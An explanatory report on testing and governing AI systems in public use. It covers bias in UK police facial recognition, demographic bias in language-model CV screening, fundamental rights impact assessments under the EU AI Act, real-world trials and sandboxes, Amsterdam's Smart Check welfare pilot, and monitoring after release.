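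The gap between Black and white women at 0.8 is well established, but its size is uncertain. The 9.9% comes from only 60 Black women, each searched about ten times, and the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The 0.1% for white women comes from about one false match in roughly 800 searches, so the ratio of "almost 100 times" reported in the press is very uncertain.

A false match mainly harms the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly returns, since that person may become a suspect. The NPL therefore also estimated who would appear in false matches if the photographs police submitted had the same ethnic and gender mix as the people they arrest. At 0.7, white men would be the largest group, with 29% of the top false matches, and Black women would account for 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of submitted photographs can matter more than bias in the algorithm.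 That is true of the totals, but Black women made up only about 1% of arrests in the data, so their share of false matches would be about nine times their share of arrests. The real database has a different mix of faces from the test database, which could change these figures.

The NPL considers a system equitable if its performance does not differ between groups, or if the difference is not statistically significant or has no real consequence for the people affected. The significance condition is a weak safeguard, because a difference is less likely to be significant in a small test. At 0.9, for example, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The NPL did not count this gap of seven percentage points as significant, because its p-value was 0.051, above the cut-off of 0.05.

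An earlier NPL test of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, also found that fairness depended on the threshold. ID Tech Wire reported that NEC's NeoFace software produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 and no statistically significant bias at its default of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported a significant imbalance affecting Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. Scores from different products are not comparable, so a threshold that is safe for one could be unsafe for another.

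### The dispute over the match threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the database software in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

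The police lead for the database said in a statement reported by DESIblitz that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The police lead also said the police had reissued training and guidance. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

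The fall from 56% to 14% was in searches that returned any face, right or wrong, so it does not show how much the police lost. The NPL's figures suggest that a compromise was worth testing. At a threshold of 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the people it should have found, and the false match rate for Black women was 1.2% instead of 9.9%. But most of the volunteers' photographs were of good quality. Blurred CCTV images tend to get lower scores, so a higher threshold would probably lose more correct matches in real investigations than in the test.

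The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* states that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the NPL's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false matches were large.

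The official defence relies on people to catch the errors. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these checks a year later. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of press coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in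 the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. A figure that high suggests that the stricter threshold had not been restored.

The software's age may partly explain the bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes large improvements in Cognitec's later algorithms, so an update might have reduced the bias without a higher threshold. The Home Office instead bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups returned outside that range. At 7727, for example, the software found 97.4% of Asian people and 92.5% of Black people.

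This result is much better, but a test in which the software makes no errors may be too easy to reveal remaining differences. The photographs were the same ones the NPL had used for Cognitec. A test with no errors among 60 Black women also cannot rule out errors for up to about 5% of Black women. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor fairness in use and to base the settings on the NPL's results and other evidence.

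The delay in publication also limited outside scrutiny. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before commenting on it, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). It now wants every force to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces the government's plans for a law on these technologies and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

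### Language models in recruitment

Language models that screen job applications are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can change the name on a CV and leave everything else the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) used this method to compare how often each model recommended interviewing candidates of different races and sexes. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several open models.

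In simple hiring tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. The instruction stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. EU equality law also protects white applicants and men, so the direction of the bias would not make it lawful.

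Removing names from CVs may not solve the problem, because the models could also infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so a recruiter would not have noticed it by reading that reasoning. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the study and may behave differently. The finding about realistic details is still a good reason for an employer to test the exact prompt and job description it will use, and to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

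Changing the names on CVs does not detect every kind of discrimination. A model that marks down career breaks will give two identical CVs the same score whether the name is male or female, but it will select fewer women from a real pool of applicants because women take more career breaks. An employer therefore also needs to compare selection rates across groups of real applicants.

Many companies that build hiring tools get little help with such comparisons. Narayanan examined eight products that let people without specialist training build predictive models, and tried them on hiring data. These products had a similar purpose to tools that read CVs with language models, though they did not use language models for this. Very few displayed results by group, and most left users to notice and correct bias themselves.

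The causes of bias are harder to find when a provider builds its tool on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* divides a typical tool into stages that extract information from the CV, convert it into numbers, score the candidate and draw up a shortlist. Bias can enter at any stage. For example, the first stage might misread foreign qualifications, which the provider can check for by comparing the extracted information with the original CV. If the bias comes from the language model itself, the provider may have no access to the training data that would explain it, but it remains legally responsible for the finished tool.

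## Assessing the effects of a particular use on people's rights

A provider can measure how often its system makes mistakes, but how those mistakes affect people often depends on the organisation using it. Suppose two towns buy the same software to flag possibly fraudulent housing benefit claims. In each town, the software flags 400 of the 5,000 claims received each year, and 300 of the flagged claims are honest. In Town A, a caseworker phones the claimant, explains what looked odd and keeps paying the benefit in the meantime. Town B stops payment at once, gives no reason and takes two months to review the claim.

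The software's precision is 25% in both towns, but the 300 honest households it flags each year get a phone call in Town A and lose help with the rent for two months in Town B. Households in Town B can hardly contest a suspicion nobody has explained to them, and some may lose their homes. A test on past claims would not reveal this difference, because it comes from what staff do after the software flags a household.

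### How the setting changes the effect

Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, trace effects on rights to three sources, including the system's design and the technology around it. For example, a system may misjudge a minority's eligibility for benefits because its training data contain too few people from that minority. A tool that looks for cancer in medical images may work badly because the hospital's scanner is poor, which affects patients' right to health.

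The third source is the context, which matters even when the system works. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of AI video surveillance, which may be proportionate in a high-crime area but inappropriate where there is no such public interest. The same cameras also affect freedom of assembly if demonstrators march past them. A high crime rate alone would not justify the cameras, because they would still have to pass the rest of the Charter's test.

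For many rights, the assessor therefore has to answer legal and factual questions that an error rate does not answer. With privacy, the main question is often whether an organisation may use the data at all. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, discusses the Dutch system SyRI, which combined records from several public bodies to identify people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check and its safeguards too weak, problems that more accurate predictions would not have fixed.

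CECU's other example is RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. Researchers can compare its predictions with what prisoners later do. But a prisoner's ability to defend themselves depends on the procedure, such as whether they can see the score and correct a mistake in the record before someone decides on their release.

Part of the right to an effective remedy is easier to measure, since an office can count appeals and record how long they take. But these figures need interpretation. If Town B received no appeals, it may have made no mistakes, or claimants may not have known they could appeal.

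Harm to free expression may not show up in the system's data. If a town began scanning claimants' public posts for signs of undeclared income, some people would probably stop posting about their lives, including people the software never flagged. Assessors could learn this by interviewing claimants, but not by testing the software. Even so, as *Fundamental rights impact assessment* points out, assessors can follow a systematic approach and gather similar information for each use.

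### What Article 27 requires

The FRIA is the AI Act's tool for examining the setting. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some companies must carry one out before first use. Article 27(1) lists six elements, which Town B might fill in as follows.

| Element | Town B's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | Staff stop payment after a flag and review the claim later |
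| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | On every new claim, for the three years of the contract |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Tenants on low incomes and their children |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongly stopped payments, rent arrears and eviction |
| (e) Human oversight | One caseworker, who reaches a flagged claim after about two months |
| (f) What the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints | No arrangements yet |

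The entries come from different people. The provider's instructions should describe the software's known limits, and the deployer must take them into account under element (d). Only the town knows how long its caseworker takes. Simply listing these facts together can expose a problem, such as the empty last row.

The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", including one by the provider. This saves work when ten branches of one agency use a system in the same way. But the Act does not define a similar case, and Town B might copy Town A's assessment because the software and the benefit are the same. The copy would be wrong on at least elements (a), (d), (e) and (f).

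A deployer must also update the information when it considers that an element has changed. If Town A lost half its caseworkers and its phone calls started coming a month late, its original assessment would no longer describe the risk to claimants.

After the assessment, the deployer sends the results and the completed template to the market surveillance authority. The deployer may be exempt from this requirement if the authority has authorised the system urgently for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for a reply, so notifying the authority does not mean obtaining its approval.

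### How the FRIA relates to the data protection impact assessment

None of the six elements covers whether the deployer should use the system at all. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) comes closer, because it must address whether using the personal data is necessary and proportionate. The GDPR requires a DPIA when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the data.

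Many deployers will need both a FRIA and a DPIA. Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a DPIA already meets some of the FRIA obligations, the FRIA only has to complement it. For example, Town B could reuse its DPIA's description of who has access to claimants' records.

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who developed one of the main FRIA methods, argues that a DPIA is not an adequate substitute. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), he accepts that a DPIA should already look beyond data protection, but finds that in practice organisations pay little attention to other rights and justify their decisions in data protection terms. A town might then record that it stores claimants' data securely and deletes them on time, without considering what happens to a family whose payments stop.

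A combined form can reproduce the imbalance. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, is 64 pages long. About 40 pages cover data protection, and the last five cover the FRIA. Length is a crude measure of attention, and the shared opening questions include whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. Still, the table for rating harm to other rights comes near the end.

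The overlap could help enforcement. Mantelero and colleagues suggest that if deployers neglect their FRIAs, or the responsible authorities do not enforce them properly, data protection authorities could step in under the GDPR, which already requires an assessment of risks to people's rights. This would work only where the system uses personal data, but most systems that make decisions about individuals do.

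### The Commission's draft template

The AI Act requires the AI Office to supply a questionnaire for the FRIA, and the Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through its elements. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

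Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may choose a group that covers different uses, sizes of organisation and countries. The trial could reveal unclear questions before deployers have to use the final template. The Commission also plans an online version that deployers can fill in on its information platform for the Act.

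A common template will make it easier for authorities to compare assessments, but Article 27(1) contains no scale for rating the risks under element (d). Unless the final template adds one, deployers could answer every question and still have no shared way to judge which risks are worse. Several researchers have proposed methods for rating them.

### Mantelero's method

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out a model for these assessments. A project led by the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) later turned the model into a template and tested it, and Croatia's data protection authority has published a translation. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the model for researchers who apply for EU funding.

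The 2026 note comes from the Commission's research department but is not official EU guidance, though its method is meant to be consistent with the AI Act. Rijo points out that its footnotes show that the web research dates from early 2024 and that it does not mention the Digital Omnibus, so a deployer should not rely on it for dates. Its annex of examples covers 35 articles of the Charter, and a team can use it to identify rights they might otherwise overlook.

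The method has three phases. In planning and scoping, the team describes the system and its setting, lists the people and rights it could affect, and drops any rights clearly not at risk. In risk analysis, it rates the risk to each remaining right separately. In risk management, it chooses measures, puts them in place and rates the risk again. The team repeats the cycle when the technology or the setting changes.

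Each right gets four ratings, all on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

- probability: how likely the harm is;
- exposure: how many of the people concerned it could reach;
- gravity: how bad it would be for them;
- effort: how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Probability and exposure combine into likelihood, while gravity and effort combine into severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall impact on that right. The template has a matrix for each combination, but the Town B example below uses a simpler rule, which takes the level halfway between two ratings and rounds up.

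For the right to social assistance, the town rates probability as high, because three in four flags are wrong, and exposure as low, because the software flags only 8% of claimants. Likelihood is therefore medium. Gravity is very high, because a household could lose its home. Effort is high, because paying the missing benefit later does not restore a lost tenancy. Severity is therefore very high, and the overall impact is high.

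Town B then decides to keep paying claimants during the review, to tell them the reason for a flag and to finish each review within a week. An honest claimant now loses money only if the caseworker also makes a mistake, so probability falls to low. Losing a home would be as grave as before, but the town would usually discover a mistake early enough to prevent that loss, so effort falls to medium.

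| Right | Likelihood, before and after | Severity, before and after | Impact, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Medium, low | Very high, high | High, medium |
| Effective remedy | High, low | High, medium | High, medium |
| Data protection | High, high | Low, low | Medium, medium |

The data protection rating stays the same because the software still compares every claimant's details with other records. The better review procedure doesn't change that and cannot compensate for it. Mantelero and colleagues reject any overall score for a system, because a low impact on data protection and a high impact on free expression do not add up to a medium impact on rights. Canada's impact questionnaire for federal agencies, by contrast, adds points into one total.

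Refusing to average across rights prevents a team from hiding a serious interference behind several minor ones, but ratings can still offset one another within a single right. Town B rated exposure as low because it counted all 5,000 claimants. If it had counted only the 400 whom the software flags, both exposure and the original impact on social assistance would have been very high. The team should state which group it is counting and why.

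### How well the method has been tested

APDCAT tried the model on four real cases, in education, staff management, healthcare and welfare services. People from universities, the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat wrote them up. According to Mantelero and colleagues, the cases show that organisations can fit the Act's requirements into a fairly simple risk procedure. They also found that a short list of opening questions covered all the relevant areas, as long as the team added some specific to its system.

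The four cases are decent evidence that the method is workable, and most competing proposals have fewer. They are weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the organisations helped to develop the method and assessed their own projects. A convincing test would have separate teams rate the same system without seeing each other's results. Raters agree poorly in other fields, so the teams' ratings might differ by a level or more.

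Mantelero and colleagues also warn that laypeople cannot do this assessment, because it takes knowledge of fundamental rights, AI design and the social setting. A small town may have nobody with all of this knowledge. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 APDCAT released a free program for Windows, macOS and Linux that takes deployers through the four ratings for each affected right. Such a program can keep the ratings in order and apply the matrices consistently, but someone must still judge whether a two-month wait for a review is lawful.

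### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its own method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. HUDERIA is not binding and is meant to help governments and companies apply the Council's treaty on AI.

HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The assessor considers a harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. These correspond closely to gravity, exposure, effort and probability in Mantelero's method, so an organisation that has completed one assessment could reuse much of it for the other.

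The larger difference is that HUDERIA makes engagement with affected people a separate part of the process, while none of the six elements in Article 27 mentions it. HUDERIA's wider scope also covers questions that a right-by-right assessment may miss. For example, if dozens of towns relied on one company's fraud software, elected councils might lose practical control over how they run their benefits, even if no claimant suffered serious harm.

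The Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal for HUDERIA relied on long questionnaires and numerical risk scores. Mantelero criticised it in his 2024 article. The method the Council later adopted leaves more of the detail to the organisation, which makes it adaptable but makes assessments harder to compare.

### What organisations do now

Few organisations seem to use any such method yet. FRA (2025) drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and found that none of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way.

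The finding is striking because the interviewees worked with uses of AI that the Act treats as sensitive. But the study is small and does not provide an estimate for the whole EU. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, finding no structured assessments among at most 38 organisations would still be consistent with about 8% of all organisations carrying them out. The interviews also took place before the duty applied and before any official template existed. They show how much deployers have to learn, but they are weak evidence of how deployers will behave once the law obliges them to act.

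FRA finalised the study before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, so the study does not assess the later delay. FRA calls for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, described assessing rights as "good for business" because it creates legal certainty. That is plausible for a bank that would otherwise face a discrimination case, but interviews with organisations that had not done such assessments cannot show this benefit.

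### Whether assessments become paperwork

A deployer assesses its own project, often after choosing a supplier and spending money, so it has a reason to describe the risks in a way that lets the project go ahead. Article 27 sets no minimum time between the assessment and first use, so a town could fill in the template the day before it starts using the software. CECU criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and for not making public participation binding.

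The civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* mainly for public authorities. The two organisations warn against treating the assessment as a checklist and say it must inform the decision to deploy a system, rather than justify that decision afterwards. The guide divides the work into five phases.

Involving affected people can make an assessment harder to fake. Recital 96 of the AI Act suggests that deployers could consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but a recital does not oblige them to. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* builds on that recital to propose a participatory process for deployers.

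Participation is compatible with Mantelero's insistence on expertise if tenants and experts each contribute what they know. Tenants could tell Town B that local landlords begin eviction after one missed payment, which would change the gravity rating, but they may not know whether the law allows the town to compare their claims with tax records. Consultation also takes time and money, and a deployer can choose friendly representatives or ignore what they tell it. A written reply to each objection would at least show when the town has ignored one.

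Publication lets outsiders check the result. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems generally have to register their use in the EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings. A tenants' association could then compare the two towns and ask why only one of them stops payments. Police and migration authorities register in a non-public part of the database, and banks and insurers have no equivalent duty to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, because revealing exactly what triggers a flag would help fraudsters avoid it. A town could still publish its ratings, its safeguards and the number of honest claimants it had flagged.

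Participation and publication help little if nobody can stop the project. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must abandon its plan, although other laws may forbid the project. Research funding offers a stronger check. Rijo reports that Mantelero, in a note, tells ethics reviewers to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one, before the applicants' funding is approved.

A town can create a similar check by doing the assessment before it signs the contract, or by keeping the right to cancel if the result is bad. It should also decide in advance who can refuse to go ahead, and that person should not be the manager whose budget depends on savings from catching fraud.

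## Trials in real conditions and monitoring after release

Tests on recorded cases and assessments on paper predict how a system will behave once people depend on it. Those predictions can fail because the cases change, staff change how they work, or the system's own decisions alter the data.

### What laboratory tests cannot show

The people a system assesses in use may differ from those in its test data. For example, a lender that tested its credit model while unemployment was low does not know how the model will rate applicants in a recession. Data collection can also cause this mismatch. If a fraud team trains a model on the cases it chose to investigate, the training data includes only people who already looked suspicious, but the team then uses the model to assess everyone.

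Staff also adapt to a system over time, which can change the information they enter. If nurses learn that a triage system moves patients up the queue when the form mentions chest pain, they may start to mention it for any patient who worries them. The system's scores would then be less reliable than they were in the test.

Feedback arises when a system's decisions determine what data people collect next. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, quotes a Dutch data protection officer on projects that searched poor neighbourhoods for benefit fraud: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". Suppose 3% of claims are wrong in each of two districts, and a city checks 400 random claims in district A and 100 in district B. It can expect to find 12 errors in A and 3 in B. If it divides the next 500 checks in proportion to the errors found, A gets 400 again. The city could repeat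 this for years without discovering that the two districts have the same error rate.

Preventing a predicted harm can also distort the data. If a hospital's system predicts that a patient will fall and a nurse prevents the fall, the prediction appears in the log as a false alarm.

### Silent runs, staged release and randomised comparison

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. The existing process carries on, so the main added risk is the extra use of personal data. The run gives error rates on current cases and shows how often the system breaks down and how many alerts it would produce each day. Where the system and the staff disagree, the organisation has to investigate which was right. It should also investigate a random sample of cases that neither flagged, or it will not learn what both miss. A silent run cannot show how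 staff respond to alerts, because they do not see any.

In a staged release, the organisation first uses the system for a small part of the work, such as one office, and extends it only if the results meet conditions fixed in advance. This limits how many people a serious fault can affect, but it gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. If complaints fall after the first office adopts the system, the reason may be a quiet season, and the offices that volunteer first are often the most enthusiastic. Randomising the order in which offices join makes the comparison fairer.

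A randomised comparison assigns cases by chance to the system or to the existing process. It is the best way to find out whether people fare better with the system than without it, but it needs many cases. Suppose half of a benefit office's investigations are unnecessary, and a new system is meant to reduce that to 40%. The office would need about 390 investigations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and many more to detect it separately for single parents. If the same caseworkers handle both groups, what they learn from the system may affect how they treat the other cases. Randomising whole teams avoids this but requires even more cases.

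### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam spent years building a system to check welfare applications fairly, and ran a trial without consequences before using it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses code the city disclosed and results the city calculated at the newsroom's request. The newsroom worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and with MIT Technology Review, whose article appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

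The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

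The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The designers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to each characteristic. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to fall evenly across groups.

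The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in a Dutch public register, lists a data protection impact assessment and an IAMA, a Dutch assessment of how an algorithm affects human rights. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

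The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this stage was close to a silent run. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found a different pattern.

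To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant error, and more weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made none. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and error that the model had learned indirectly, and the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

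From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every new application, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, without consequences | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
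| Corrected model, in live use | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The live model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were barely more likely to find a problem than those the caseworkers had ordered. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

The increase in investigations has a fairly clear cause. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of applications that have a problem and 30% of those that do not. If 500 of 1,000 applications have a problem, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70% of its flags are correct. If only 70 have a problem, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so only 15% are correct. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set the cut-off score too low and could easily have raised it.

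The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The groups in three months of applications are fairly small, so chance may explain some of it. The correction also relied on patterns in past cases, which may not have held for new applicants.

The city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers because the model had completely replaced them. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have kept that comparison possible. A second silent run, with the corrected model and new applications, might have revealed the reversal before anyone faced a needless investigation.

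Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city wanted to find out whether the system worked, without assuming it would. By that standard the pilot succeeded, because the city measured the results by group and stopped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, saw fundamental problems in using such a model on real people at all. The pilot does not settle that dispute, because even if the model had had equal error rates, the city would still have had to answer the Participation Council's objection that screening everyone was disproportionate.

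### Trials outside a sandbox

Smart Check predates the AI Act. A similar system would now probably count as high-risk, and Article 60 would apply if the city tried it on real applicants before release. activeMind.legal's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions. The main ones are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it. No answer within 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not allow approval by silence.
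- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- The people involved give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can have their data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output.

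The provider must register the test. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. The authority can inspect without warning. The provider remains liable for any damage.

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people concerned. Article 60 has no similar exception for silent runs, so a provider planning one on live cases should ask the authority whether it needs approval.

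Consent protects applicants but makes the test results harder to interpret. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out the requirement that people agree freely, after being clearly told the test's aims and any inconvenience. Someone who needs welfare to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse. If refusal is easy, people with something to hide may be the first to opt out, and the test population will differ from the real one. Reversibility also has limits, because a city that disregards a wrong flag still cannot undo a home visit the flag led to.

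These conditions apply only before release. Once a system has passed the Act's checks, a deployer can introduce it office by office without seeking consent under Article 60. A provider might try to avoid the conditions by skipping the trial and calling its first live use a release, but it would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems from the start. That is a considerable deterrent once those requirements apply.

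Article 60 originally covered only Annex III uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to products such as lifts and medical devices. The changes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A new Article 60a lets national governments allow trials of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery under their own frameworks. Those frameworks must include the time limit and the consent rule, but need not require that outputs be reversible, presumably because a manoeuvre such as a swerve cannot be undone.

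### Trials inside a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Under the amended rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real conditions, and the authority gives guidance on risks, mitigations and legal requirements. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that cannot be effectively mitigated.

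When a provider finishes in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The provider can use it as evidence of compliance, and other authorities must take it "positively into account". The public can see the report only if the provider and the authority both agree. However, authorities must publish annual reports on the sandbox as a whole, or summaries of those reports.

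A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the *EU AI Act*, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Under Article 76, the authority may also waive Article 60's time limit for tests inside a sandbox and, more surprisingly, its requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. Article 57 still requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk, so careless use of the second waiver would be hard to defend.

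Each EU country must have at least one sandbox or take part in a shared one. The European Parliament and Council moved the deadline for this from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin. A company that waits for its national sandbox may therefore have to comply before it has finished testing. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

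Few countries had a sandbox running as the original deadline approached. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), only Spain's was running in an August 2025 count, and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the experience led the Spanish authority, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act. These are useful to other providers while official EU guidance is still missing, but they are not evidence that the 12 systems became safer. That would require published results from before and after the tests.

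The wider evidence has the same gap. Sandboxes for financial technology began in the UK in 2016, and Marcelin cites studies in which they reduced legal uncertainty and attracted investment. Neither result is much evidence about harm to customers. Marcelin also warns that providers may choose the least strict sandbox if countries fund and run them differently.

### Monitoring after release

*Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must keep this effort proportionate to the technology and its risks, and follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the analysis covers how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

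The Commission was originally going to impose a template for the plan. The amended article instead requires it to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council describe the template as voluntary. That date leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use the template before their duties begin.

A useful log connects each output with what happened next. For a system that flags benefit claims, it would record:

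- the version of the model and its cut-off score;
- the input data, the score and any fault or missing data;
- what the caseworker did and whether they overruled the system;
- the final result, including any successful appeal.

Much of this information belongs to the deployer, so the provider should secure access to it in the contract. The Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can take longer.

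Drift is a change over time that makes a system's earlier test results less reliable. The people or inputs may change, or the same inputs may come to mean something else. For example, irregular income might suggest an error one year but be ordinary the next, after many people take up delivery work.

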